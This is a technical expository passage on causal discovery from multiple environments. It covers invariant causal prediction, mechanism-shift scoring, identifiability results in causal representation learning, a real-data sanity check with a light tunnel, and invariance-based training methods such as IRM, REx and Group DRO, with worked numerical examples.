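When only g changes in the running example, {X₁} and the empty set both have a ratio of 1. With equal priors and plenty of data, X₁ then gets a probability of about one half, whereas the intersection rule returns no variables. But if only the variance of X₁ changes, {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} tie, and X₂ gets a probability of one half even though it isn't a cause. The probabilities are more informative than the intersection, but they lack its guarantee against false causes.

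The exact version still has to check all 2ᵖ subsets. Wu and colleagues therefore also give an approximation that adjusts one probability per feature. They report that it ran on 6,169 yeast genes without preselection and predicted more accurately than earlier methods. Zhang and colleagues object that such approximations don't guarantee finding the best subset. They instead give each feature a 0-or-1 variable and use a mixed-integer solver, which rules out whole families of subsets without checking each one and bounds how far its best solution could be from the optimum.

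For each feature, Zhang and colleagues look for the most nearly invariant subset that leaves the feature out. If even that subset clearly varies between environments, every invariant subset must contain the feature, so it is a cause. In the running example, the subsets without X₁ are the empty set and {X₂}. The empty set is perfectly invariant when only g changes, so the method leaves open whether X₁ is a cause. When the variance of X₁ changes too, both subsets vary, and the method identifies X₁ as a cause.

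Their check is also stricter than the faster of Peters and colleagues' two tests, which fits one regression to all the data and compares only the errors between environments. If the slope is 1 in one environment and −1 in another, with the same spread of X in both, the joint slope is 0. The errors then have the same variance in both environments, so the faster test does not detect the change in slope.

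Finding an exactly invariant subset is still hard in the worst case. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gu and others which proves that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that an algorithm that was fast in every case would also provide a fast way to solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows one.

### When the target's mechanism changes, or a common cause is hidden

The guarantee fails if the target's own mechanism changes. If Y ← X₁ + U becomes Y ← 2X₁ + U in the second environment, the test rejects {X₁}. Usually it rejects the other subsets too, and the method returns nothing, which is unhelpful but not false. But a wrong subset might pass. Peters and colleagues prove that in that case, under some further assumptions, the returned features are still at least indirect causes of Y. They also suggest accepting a subset if it is invariant in all but V of the environments, where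 V is the largest number in which the analyst thinks the target's mechanism may have changed. This version needs at least three environments, because with two and V = 1, only one is left and there is nothing to compare it with.

A hidden common cause creates a different problem, because regression no longer gives the causal coefficient. Suppose that L is latent and that L, N and U are independent with variance 1:

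X ← L + N
Y ← X + L + U

The slope of Y on X is 1.5, because X also carries information about L. In a second environment, the assignment is X ← 2(L + N), and the slope falls to 1.25. The test therefore rejects {X}, and the method misses X as a cause even though its effect on Y is the same in both environments.

Peters and colleagues propose a weaker test for this case, which is to look for any coefficient c that gives Y − cX the same distribution in every environment. The true value c = 1 passes, since it leaves L + U, with variance 2 in both. But c = 4/3 also passes, leaving a variance of 14/9 in both. The two environments therefore show that X affects Y but not how strongly. Adding a third environment with X ← 3(L + N) rules out c = 4/3, leaving only c = 1, because the variance for c = 4/3 is 2 there instead of 14/9, while the variance for c = 1 is still 2.

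Whether two environments are enough depends on how they differ. Peters and colleagues prove that two are enough if the second adds independent noise to the features, even with many features. The weaker test also assumes that L has the same distribution in every environment. It is slow with several features because ordinary regression can no longer supply the candidate coefficients.

### From one target to the whole graph

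An analyst cannot find the whole causal graph by applying invariant causal prediction to each variable in turn. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) point out in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* that this would require every variable's mechanism to stay the same across environments, leaving no changes to learn from. They instead assume that only some mechanisms differ between environments, without specifying which.

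For two variables, they prove that if exactly one of the two mechanisms changes, the wrong causal direction shows two changes, as in the opening example. If both mechanisms change, both directions show two changes, so counting changes does not reveal which direction is correct.

For larger graphs, Perry and colleagues define the *Mechanism Shift Score*. For each candidate graph, it counts how often a variable's distribution given its supposed causes differs between two environments, summed over all variables and all pairs of environments. The true graph never has a higher score than any other. Comparing pairs matters because, across many environments, every mechanism may change at least once. Suppose X causes Y, environment B differs from A only in the spread of X, and C differs from B only in how Y depends on X. The true direction scores 1 for A and B, 1 for B and C, and 2 for A and C, a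 total of 4, while the reverse direction scores 2 for each pair, a total of 6. Counting only whether each mechanism changed anywhere among the three environments gives 2 for both directions, so it can't distinguish them.

The theorem says how quickly the true graph stands out. Suppose that each mechanism differs between any two environments with probability ρ, that there are n environments, and that M graphs are compatible with the independences in the data. The probability that the true graph is not the only one with the lowest score is then at most

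M × (1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^⌊n/2⌋

where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. For three variables that are all directly connected, M = 6. Getting this bound below 5% takes 34 environments if ρ = 0.5 and 102 if ρ = 0.1, or equally if ρ = 0.9. Changes that are very rare or very common both teach little. These figures are worst cases, and in simulations with six variables a handful of environments already recovered many of the arrows.

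The theorem assumes that the same graph holds in every environment and that any hidden common cause is constant within each one. It also assumes that a change in one mechanism carries no information about the others, and that faithfulness holds, which means that no independence in the data results from effects that happen to cancel. Perry and colleagues add that it is hard to check whether changes are sparse. They tried the method on measurements of 11 proteins in 9 experimental conditions. They took the connections from the accepted network and tested only the directions of the arrows, most of which agreed with that network.

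Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, name the two ways that changes between environments can reveal which of two variables causes the other. In *cause variability*, the distribution of the cause changes while the rule for the effect stays fixed, as in the example at the start. In *mechanism variability*, the rule changes while the distribution of the cause stays fixed. For example, suppose the variance of X stays at 1 and the effect of X on Y doubles. If the arrow is reversed, both the distribution of the supposed cause and the rule change, because the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5 and the slope of X on Y falls from 0.5 to 0.4. They prove that either kind of variability is enough to identify the direction between two variables, given faithfulness.

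An earlier theorem by Guo and others covers the case in which both mechanisms vary independently of each other. Simply counting changes would fail there, but comparing many environments still gives a clue to the causal direction. If X causes Y, the variance of X is unrelated to the strength of its effect on Y. In the reverse direction, the variance of Y and the slope of X on Y tend to be related, because both rise when the variance of X rises.

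### Can three environments be enough for any graph?

These results either need more environments as the graph grows or cover only two variables. Montagna (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, proved that three environments, one base and two auxiliary, can be enough for a graph of any size with nonlinear mechanisms. That proof required Gaussian noise and environments that differ only in noise scale. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, removed both restrictions.

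The argument is easiest to follow for X → Y. The function that turns noise into data is the same in every environment, so subtracting the log density of (x, y) in an auxiliary environment from the log density in the base environment cancels the term for how that function stretches the density. Differentiating the difference with respect to y leaves a quantity that depends only on Y's noise, multiplied by an unknown factor that is the same in all environments. Dividing by the corresponding result for the other auxiliary environment removes this factor. The ratio for Y therefore depends only on Y's noise and is independent of X. The ratio for X involves the noise of both variables, so it is not independent of Y.

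Suppose that in the linear model Y = X + U, the variance of X is 1, 2 and 4 in the three environments, and the variance of U is 1, 4 and 2. The ratio for Y is then 1.5 for every record, but the ratio for X varies between records. It is 2/3 when Y equals X, and 3/2 when X is 0 and Y is not. In a larger graph, the analyst finds a variable whose ratio is independent of all the others, places it last in the causal order, removes it and repeats. Recovering unmeasured variables is harder and generally takes more environments.

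This result requires strong assumptions. The graph has no cycles and no hidden common causes, and the noise can in principle be worked out exactly from the data. The function that produces each variable from its causes and its noise is the same in every environment. Faithfulness holds, and certain exceptional combinations of environments are ruled out. The distribution of every variable's noise must also shift in both auxiliary environments.

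This last condition is nearly the opposite of what the other methods need. Invariant causal prediction requires the target's noise to stay the same, and Perry and colleagues require some mechanisms, including their noise, to stay the same. Three hospitals that differ only in the age of their patients would satisfy invariant causal prediction but not Montagna and Locatello's theorem. Montagna and Locatello show that an analyst can tell from the data when some of the noise has not shifted, but they leave open how much of the graph the analyst could still recover.

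The evidence so far comes from synthetic data. Montagna and Locatello generated graphs with 3 to 20 variables and 3,000 records per environment, and scored the estimated causal order from 0 (no errors) to 1 (every arrow contradicted). Their algorithm averaged about 0.1 on the smallest graphs and 0.3 on the largest, while four established methods did no better than a random order. But those four methods were built for a single environment, and half of the mechanisms were linear with Gaussian noise, which such methods cannot solve even in principle. The main experiments also used Gaussian noise throughout, so they do not test the step beyond Montagna's earlier theorem. Montagna and Locatello present the algorithm as a check on the theory, not a serious proposal for practical use.

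## How many environments does it take to recover variables nobody measured?

Invariant causal prediction and the other methods for measured variables start from a table in which each column is a possible cause. A camera instead records thousands of pixel values, each of which depends on several variables, such as the brightness of a lamp and the angle of a filter in front of it. *Causal representation learning* is the attempt to recover those underlying variables, and the causal graph that connects them, from such data.

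Most theorists use the model x = f(z), where x is the list of readings, z is a list of d latent variables, and f is the *mixing function* that turns latent variables into readings. They assume that f is the same in every environment, so only the mechanisms that produce z may change. They also assume that different values of z never give the same readings, since otherwise no method could work back from x to z. The analyst sees x and knows which environment each record came from, but does not know z, f or the graph.

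### Rotating the latent variables

Suppose that z₁ and z₂ are independent and that each follows N(0, 1). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2
u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

These are also independent, and each follows N(0, 1). If an analyst treats u as the latent variables and changes f so that it first undoes the rotation, the distribution of readings is exactly the same. This works for any rotation angle, so even unlimited data from this environment leave infinitely many candidates for z. If z₁ is the brightness of the lamp and z₂ is the angle of the filter, u₁ is a mixture of the two that no single knob controls.

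Non-Gaussian latent variables are easier to recover, but only if f is linear. Rotating two independent uniform variables makes them dependent, so an analyst who assumes independence can reject the rotation. If f can be nonlinear, even independent latent variables remain undetermined, a 1999 result from which *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) starts. Causal links between the variables add a further ambiguity. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) points out that replacing the causal variables with the noise terms that went into them gives a model that fits the data equally well but has no arrows in its graph.

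Suppose the variance of z₂ rises to 4 in a second environment while that of z₁ stays the same. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ is half the difference between the two variances, so it rises from 0 to 1.5. An analyst who assumes that the latent variables are independent in both environments can therefore reject u. The same argument excludes every rotation except those that swap the variables or flip their signs. But the change has to affect the latent variables unequally. If both variances rise to 4, u₁ and u₂ stay independent and the second environment rules out no rotations.

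### Finding the variable that changed

When the latent variables affect each other, the analyst can no longer rely on independence. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give a small example in which Z₂ causes Z₁ and both affect two readings:

Z₂ ← N(0, 1)
Z₁ ← −Z₂ + N(0, 1)
X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂
X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂

Call this the baseline. In another environment, the variance of Z₂ falls to ¼ and everything else stays the same. The analyst sees only X₁ and X₂ and computes their covariance matrix in each environment (a semicolon separates the rows):

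| | Baseline | Z₂ less variable |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance matrix | (20, −16; −16, 13) | (8, −7; −7, 6.25) |
| Its inverse | (3.25, 4; 4, 5) | (6.25, 7; 7, 8) |

The inverse matrices differ by (3, 3; 3, 3). This difference points in the direction (1, 1), which corresponds to X₁ + X₂. Adding the two equations for the readings gives X₁ + X₂ = Z₂, so Z₂ is the variable that changed.

It works because of how a Gaussian density is built. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the density is −½ times a sum of squares, and the inverse covariance matrix holds the coefficients of that sum. The causal model contributes one square for each mechanism:

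Baseline: Z₂² + (Z₁ + Z₂)²
Z₂ less variable: 4Z₂² + (Z₁ + Z₂)²

Subtracting cancels the square for the mechanism that stayed the same and leaves 3Z₂², or 3(X₁ + X₂)².

These two environments do not show whether Z₂ affects Z₁. Let W = Z₁ + Z₂, which is the noise in Z₁. W is independent of Z₂ in both environments, so a model with latent variables W and Z₂ and no arrow between them fits all the data exactly.

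A third environment resolves the ambiguity if it comes from a *perfect intervention* on Z₁, which cuts the variable off from its causes and gives it fresh noise. Z₁ now follows N(0, 1) whatever Z₂ is. If W were the true latent variable, a perfect intervention on it would make it independent of Z₂, but W and Z₂ are now correlated. Up to scale, the only combination of readings uncorrelated with X₁ + X₂ in this environment is ½X₁ + X₂, which equals Z₁. In the baseline, Z₁ and Z₂ have a covariance of −1, so a causal link connects them. The link runs from Z₂ to Z₁, because cutting Z₁ off from its causes removed the correlation.

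Squires and colleagues turn this into a procedure for any number of latent variables. They prove that the difference between the inverse matrices has rank 1 if the changed variable has no causes and rank 2 otherwise. Their algorithm therefore starts with a variable whose difference has rank 1, removes its direction from the data, and repeats. Given a baseline and one perfect intervention on each of the d latent variables (d + 1 environments in all), it recovers the variables and the graph, apart from labels and scales. With fewer than d single-variable interventions, in some cases no method can recover them. For two measured variables, by contrast, one intervention is enough to find the direction of the arrow between them.

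*Soft* interventions change how a variable depends on its causes without removing that dependence. One soft intervention on each latent variable reveals only which variables are upstream of which.

### When the mixing function bends

If f is nonlinear, covariance matrices no longer contain enough information, and the analyst has to compare whole distributions. Suppose that environments A and B each contain a perfect intervention on the same latent variable zᵢ but give it different distributions. The density of the readings at any point is the density of z multiplied by a factor for how f stretches space there. Dividing the density in A by the density in B cancels that factor, along with every mechanism except the one for zᵢ:

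density of x in A / density of x in B = p_A(zᵢ) / p_B(zᵢ)

The analyst can estimate the left side from the readings, and the right side depends on zᵢ alone. If zᵢ follows N(0, 1) in A and N(1, 1) in B, the logarithm of the ratio is ½ − zᵢ. The analyst can therefore recover zᵢ, up to scale and shift, without knowing f.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that one such pair for each latent variable, 2d environments in all, is enough to recover the variables and the graph for any smooth invertible f and any smooth mechanisms. The analyst must know which two environments share a target, but not what the target is. A laboratory might know this if it repeats an experiment with a different setting of the same equipment. Each recovered variable may still be a stretched or squeezed version of the true one, and the paper shows that no further interventions could remove that ambiguity.

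Comparing an intervention with the baseline is harder because the ratio, p_A(zᵢ)/p(zᵢ given its causes), also involves the causes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues still prove that, for two latent variables, a baseline and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough, as long as the mechanisms do not match in a finely tuned way.

Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, drop the requirement to know the pairs and the assumption of faithfulness. They still use two perfect interventions on each latent variable and add a baseline, for 2d + 1 environments. Buchholz and others prove that one perfect intervention on each variable plus a baseline is enough for any smooth invertible f if the latent variables follow a linear Gaussian model.

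### Changing several variables at once

Intervening on exactly one latent variable seems hard to do before anyone knows what the latent variables are. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) raise this objection in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* and instead allow every mechanism to change in every environment, as long as the graph stays the same. They assume that f and the mechanisms are linear. They also assume that at most one noise term is Gaussian and that no two have the same distribution, so that an analyst can separate the noise terms within each environment.

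Under these conditions, d environments are enough to recover the graph. A latent variable with p causes has p + 1 numbers that can change: the p weights on its causes and the scale of its noise. To distinguish them, the analyst needs p + 1 environments in which they vary independently. No variable in the graph has more than d − 1 causes, so p + 1 is at most d.

The latent variables themselves remain partly mixed. In the example above, suppose an environment weakens the arrow into Z₁ instead of cutting it, so that Z₁ ← −½Z₂ + noise. The analyst could then replace Z₁ with Z₁ + cZ₂ for almost any c. The new variable equals (c − 1)Z₂ plus noise in the baseline and (c − ½)Z₂ plus noise in the other environment, so it fits the same graph.

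An additional variable can remove this freedom. Suppose that Z₁ affects some Y that Z₂ does not affect directly. Replacing Z₁ would then require an extra arrow from Z₂ to Y, with a weight that always stays in proportion to the weight on Z₁. Jin and Syrgkanis rule this out with their assumption about independent variation. The mixing therefore affects only a latent variable with a cause that also directly affects everything the variable affects. Jin and Syrgkanis call this the *surrounded-node ambiguity* and prove that no method can remove it without interventions that cut arrows. The ambiguity remains even if a soft intervention comes arbitrarily close to cutting an arrow.

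Ng and colleagues obtain a similar result for any smooth invertible f, with nonlinear latent mechanisms and additive Gaussian noise. Their result requires more environments, and even two latent variables joined by an arrow need eight.

*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) reduces the number of environments needed. In its linear model, an intervention holds several latent variables at fixed values, without the analyst knowing which ones. For any two latent variables, some environment must fix the first but not the second, and another must fix the second but not the first. Four environments are enough for six variables, because each variable can be fixed in a different pair of environments. Thirteen are enough for up to 1,716 variables, with each fixed in a different set of six. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of latent variables.

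A variable with a fixed value adds no variation, so when an environment fixes three of six latent variables, the readings can vary in only three directions. Comparing these directions across environments reveals which variables each environment fixed. Lee and colleagues also need data from every environment at two noise levels, and the noise of each latent variable must change by a different factor between them. These different factors serve the same purpose as the unequal variances in the rotation example. For 1,000 latent variables, the method needs 28 datasets, because 13 interventions and a baseline are each measured at two noise levels.

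In the table, m is the number of pairs of latent variables that remain dependent given all the others. "All" means that the graph and every latent variable are recovered, except for the variables' labels and scales.

| Theorem | Mixing function f | Latent mechanisms | Changes between environments | Environments | What is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect intervention on each variable | d + 1 | All |
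| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Smooth, invertible | Any smooth | Two perfect interventions on each variable, known pairs | 2d | All |
| Varıcı and colleagues | Smooth, invertible | Any smooth | Two perfect interventions on each variable, unknown pairs | 2d + 1 | All |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Linear | Linear, non-Gaussian noise | Any number of mechanisms | d | Graph; some variables stay mixed with their causes |
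| Ng and colleagues | Smooth, invertible | Nonlinear, additive Gaussian noise | Any number of mechanisms | At least 2d + m + 1 | Graph; some variables stay mixed with their causes |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Several variables fixed at once, two noise levels | Order of log d | All |

Squires and colleagues prove that d interventions can be necessary, while Lee and colleagues need only about log d. The results are compatible because the lower limit of d applies only to interventions on one variable at a time. An environment that changes one latent variable out of 1,000 separates it from the other 999 but doesn't distinguish those from each other, whereas an environment that changes half of them divides the set in two. The number of environments can't be much lower than log d with this kind of data. Lee and colleagues note that analysts would need that many even if they could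 measure every latent variable and knew which ones each environment changed.

Jin and Syrgkanis found a similar contrast. They need only d environments when everything changes at once, but if each environment is a soft intervention on a single variable, the number needed grows with d² in the worst case. This is because the weights into a variable with several causes must change several times, and an environment that changes only one variable's weights doesn't help with the others. Perfect interventions require fewer environments because they set all the weights into a variable to zero at once.

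### When a latent variable's mechanism never changes

The variable that stays the same determines what an analyst cannot learn. If only Z₂ changes in the linear example, the analyst can recover Z₂ but cannot distinguish Z₁ from Z₁ plus a multiple of Z₂, or tell whether an arrow connects Z₁ and Z₂.

If the perfect intervention on Z₁ is the only change, the difference between the inverse matrices has rank 2, which shows that the changed variable has a cause, so the analyst recovers the graph. Squires and colleagues report preliminary computations suggesting that the variables themselves remain undetermined, and the example agrees. The analyst could instead take Z₁ − 2Z₂ and 2Z₁ + Z₂ as the latent variables. The variance of 2Z₁ + Z₂ is 5 in both environments, as expected for a cause that the intervention doesn't change. Z₁ − 2Z₂ is correlated with it in the baseline and independent of it after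 the intervention, as expected for an effect that has been cut off from its cause. With Gaussian noise, no amount of data from these two environments can distinguish this pair from the true one.

With a nonlinear f, von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem also does not apply if any latent variable lacks its pair of interventions. But the density ratio for each complete pair still depends on only one variable, so the analyst can recover those variables one by one. Lee and colleagues' condition also fails if there is a variable that no environment fixes. Jin and Syrgkanis's theorem, however, allows the mechanism of a latent variable with no causes to stay the same in every environment, because that variable has no weights that need to vary and its noise is not Gaussian.

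An analyst can also look for what stays constant. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues prove that if a group of latent variables shares a property that holds across several datasets, such as an unchanged joint distribution, a method can separate that group from everything else. The variables inside the group, or block, remain mixed together. The analyst must know which datasets share the property and how many variables the block contains. The remaining variables generally cannot be recovered unless they are independent of the block.

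This kind of recovery does not require causal interventions. Yao and colleagues simulated a chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃ and replaced z₂ with independent draws, while z₃ kept responding to the old value of z₂. A real intervention on z₂ would have made z₃ respond to the new value. They report that methods designed for interventions still worked on this data because the distribution of z₁ and z₃ stayed the same.

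A latent variable that has the same value in every record is harder to recover than one with a constant mechanism. The readings vary in one fewer direction, so the analyst counts d − 1 latent variables, and f absorbs the effect of the missing one, just as the intercept absorbed the effect of W when W was always 1.

### From theorems to data

The counts in the table assume unlimited data from each environment. In simulations that satisfied Squires and colleagues' assumptions, with five latent variables and ten readings, errors shrank steadily as the samples grew from 2,500 to 250,000 records. They also built a more realistic simulation from measurements of lung cancer cells. Its effects were weaker, so they used between 1 million and 100 million records. The real dataset contained 90,000 cells. Jin and Syrgkanis's algorithm recovered the exact graph in about 80% of simulated models with five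 to ten latent variables. For linear models with single-variable interventions, Lee and colleagues cite an earlier error bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of records, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

Simulated data follow the rules their designers wrote, and with most real data nobody knows the true latent variables. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) avoids both problems by using an optical experiment. The apparatus is a light tunnel with a coloured light source at one end, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. A computer sets the five latent variables: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The images and sensor readings are x.

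The physics is simple. Pixel values are roughly proportional to the light settings until the camera overexposes, and the filters dim the light according to the angle between them. When Gamella and colleagues trained a network with the true inputs as labels, it recovered all five from new images, so the images contain the necessary information. They then tested three methods that don't use these labels on both the real data and data from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

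Buchholz and others designed the contrastive method to go with their theorem. It received 10,000 images from each of the six environments the theorem requires, a baseline and one intervention on each of the five inputs. CITRIS, a method for sequences, received information about which input changed at each step. The table gives averages over five random starts.

| Method and measure | Real data | Simulated data |
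|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: correlation with the true inputs (1 is best) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: errors in the graph (0 is best) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average match with the right input (1 is best) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: highest match with a wrong input (0 is best) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on the simulated images but failed on the real ones, where each random start gave a very different graph. Gamella and colleagues attribute this to noise. The light source flickers 2,000 times a second, the sensors add noise, and the filter angles change the relative strength of the two. The method's software assumes that the same inputs always give the same image. The researchers suggest that noise makes it harder to detect interventions among the latent variables, which is already a delicate statistical task.

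CITRIS failed on both kinds of data, so noise cannot be the whole explanation. Gamella and colleagues could not find the exact cause, but they suspect that a failure in one of CITRIS's many parts, which interact during training, spreads to the rest. They also left out a step of the original procedure that uses the true inputs to choose among trained models, because a real user would not have those inputs.

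The remaining method looks for what different recordings of the same moment have in common. It recovered the three colours from the images and a set of light and current readings. But it failed to recover the filter angle from the images and an angle sensor, even though the sensor reports that angle almost directly. The part of the network that processes images had not picked up the angle. A network with the same architecture did pick it up when given labels, so Gamella and colleagues conjecture that the angle is hard to find in the images without them. The results on simulated data were about equally poor.

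To guard against their own errors, they reproduced simulated experiments from the original papers, searched widely over training settings, and consulted the designers of the contrastive method and of the method that compares recordings. For CITRIS and the comparison method, they still cannot rule out the choice of network or a shortage of data as a cause. They conclude that theory is no longer the only obstacle and that turning it into reliable software deserves as much effort as developing the theory.

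The experiment tests only assumptions about f. The computer drew the inputs from an artificial causal model that suited each method, so the results do not show whether real latent variables follow such models. A method that passed might still fail on a more complex system, but failure on a system this simple is a bad sign for harder applications.

Yao and colleagues tried a related idea on videos of ants, some exposed to a chemical, to estimate the chemical's effect on grooming. With pooled training, the bias in the estimate was as large as the effect. Adding a penalty for unequal errors across videos reduced the bias to 20% of the effect when only some of the videos had labels. This is a useful improvement in an estimate that depends on the latent variables, but nobody could check whether the network had recovered the variables themselves.

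Other recent tests use simulated data, where the true latent variables are known. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides realistic simulated images and videos. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses CausalVerse, citing the difficulty of labeling latent variables in real data. *CIDER-FM* (2026) returns to real measurements from the light tunnel, but its model predicts how the red light affects one of the sensors while the filter angles stay hidden, and does not try to recover them.

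## Can a neural network be trained to keep only what is stable?

To make reliable predictions from images, a network may not need to recover every latent variable. It may be enough to use only features whose relation to the target is the same in every environment. Invariant causal prediction looks for such features among measured variables by testing subsets of them, but subsets of pixels aren't meaningful. Several methods therefore change the quantity that training minimises so that the network learns which features to use.

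### One output layer for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues split a network into two parts. The *representation* Φ turns an input into features, and the output layer w turns the features into a prediction. Their method, *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), looks for a representation on which one output layer is the best possible in every training environment at once:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w
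subject to: in each environment e, no other output layer on Φ has a lower error than w

Here Rᵉ is the error in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. The problem has two levels, because checking the condition requires minimising the error separately in each environment.

For squared error and other common measures, the best output layer returns the average of Y given the features. If one layer is best in every environment, that average is the same in every environment, at least for feature values that occur in all of them. Suppose 80% of green pictures show cows in one country and 90% in another. The best output for a green picture is 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, so no single layer is best in both, and Φ has to drop greenness. Unlike invariant causal prediction, IRM does not require the errors to have the same spread in every environment, because Arjovsky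 and colleagues want to allow the noise in Y to vary.

Networks cannot easily solve a two-level problem, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes the output layer at the number 1 and lets Φ produce the prediction itself. With a linear output layer this costs nothing, since doubling Φ and halving w leaves the predictions unchanged. IRMv1 minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero when scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. The number λ sets how heavily training penalises a nonzero derivative.

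In the running example, with g = 1 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, the pooled weights were 2/3 for X₁ and 4/9 for X₂. For that predictor, the derivative is +0.15 at g = 1, where shrinking the predictions by about 5% would help, and −0.15 at g = 0.5, where enlarging them by about 7% would help. These derivatives cancel in the pooled data, so pooled training leaves the weights unchanged. IRMv1 squares them before adding, so both add to the predictor's penalty. For a predictor that uses X₁ alone, both derivatives are zero.

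### Red and green digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. Even a model that recognises every digit from its shape can therefore predict the final label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the final label for 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

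So colour is the better guide during training but a very poor one afterwards. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4 (0.2) | 17.1 (0.6) |
| IRM | 70.8 (0.9) | 66.9 (2.5) |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5 (0.2) | 73.0 (0.4) |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

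IRM lost about 17 points of accuracy in training and gained about 50 in the test, which left it 6 points behind a model trained on images without colour. The network still depended somewhat on colour, mostly where its output was extreme. Few images produce such outputs, and Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that the differences between environments there were too small to estimate.

The result shows that a network can learn to rely less on a feature without being told which one. But the problem is unusually simple, with one spurious feature whose predictive strength clearly differs between two labelled environments. Arjovsky and colleagues also point out that other methods could solve it equally well, including methods that match the features of images with the same label.

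### Other quantities to compare

*Risk extrapolation* (REx) asks for equal errors instead of a shared output layer. Its usual form, V-REx, minimises

Σₑ Rᵉ + β · Var(Rᵉ)

where Var(Rᵉ) is the variance of the errors across environments. The reasoning is that if a predictor's error already varies among the training environments, it will probably be worse in a more extreme one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) proves that as β grows without limit, so does this quantity, unless all the training errors are equal. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, proposed a small change to the penalty, with a theoretical account of what it achieves. Equal errors are the wrong goal when the noise in Y varies. In Arjovsky and colleagues' original numerical example, X₁ alone has an error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so V-REx would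 penalise the correct predictor.

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO), from a 2019 paper by Sagawa and others, minimises the error in the worst environment:

maxₑ Rᵉ

Group DRO protects against high error in the hardest training environment, but it is not designed to find stable features. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, its solution satisfies the same equations as pooled training with the environments mixed in some other proportion. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) describes Group DRO as interpolating between the training errors and REx as extrapolating beyond them. If two environments have errors of 1 and 2, an average with non-negative weights lies between 1 and 2. One form of REx also allows negative weights, so weights of −1 and 2 give an error of 3, as if there were a third, harder environment.

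A method based on *gradient agreement*, from *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo and others, 2020), changes how training adjusts the network. In its strictest form, it adjusts a parameter θⱼ by

−mⱼ · averageₑ(∂Rᵉ/∂θⱼ)

times the step size, where mⱼ is 1 if the derivative has the same sign in every environment and 0 otherwise. An adjustment that helps in one environment and hurts in another probably exploits a local pattern. In the running example, however, giving X₂ some weight helps whenever g is positive. At g = 1 and g = 0.5 the gradients agree, and the rule lets X₂ in.

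The table compares predictors trained on the running example at g = 1 and g = 0.5. The last column gives each predictor's error in a new environment where g = −1.

| Predictor | Weights on X₁ and X₂ | g = 1 | g = 0.5 | g = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.67 and 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 2.89 |
| Group DRO | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 2.48 |
| Wrong predictor that satisfies IRM | 0 and 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 6.00 |
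| Wrong predictor that satisfies REx | 1 and 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.67 |
| X₁ alone | 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

X₂ alone satisfies IRM's condition because its best weight is the same in both environments. Its average training error is 1.0, the same as for X₁, so IRM does not favor X₁, the cause. REx rejects X₂ alone because its errors differ between the environments, but it cannot reject X₁ + ⅔X₂, which has an error of 1.0 in both. A third training environment, such as g = −1, would rule out both wrong predictors.

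### How many environments are enough?

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models. If the input has d dimensions and the representation keeps r of them, a predictor that satisfies the condition in at least d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments also satisfies it in every other environment. The running example has d = 2 and r = 1, so the guarantee requires three environments. In their simulations with ten causes and ten effects, three environments were enough for IRM to estimate the weights far more accurately than pooled training, usually by orders of magnitude. They could not prove a similar guarantee for nonlinear networks, which are the reason for using the method.

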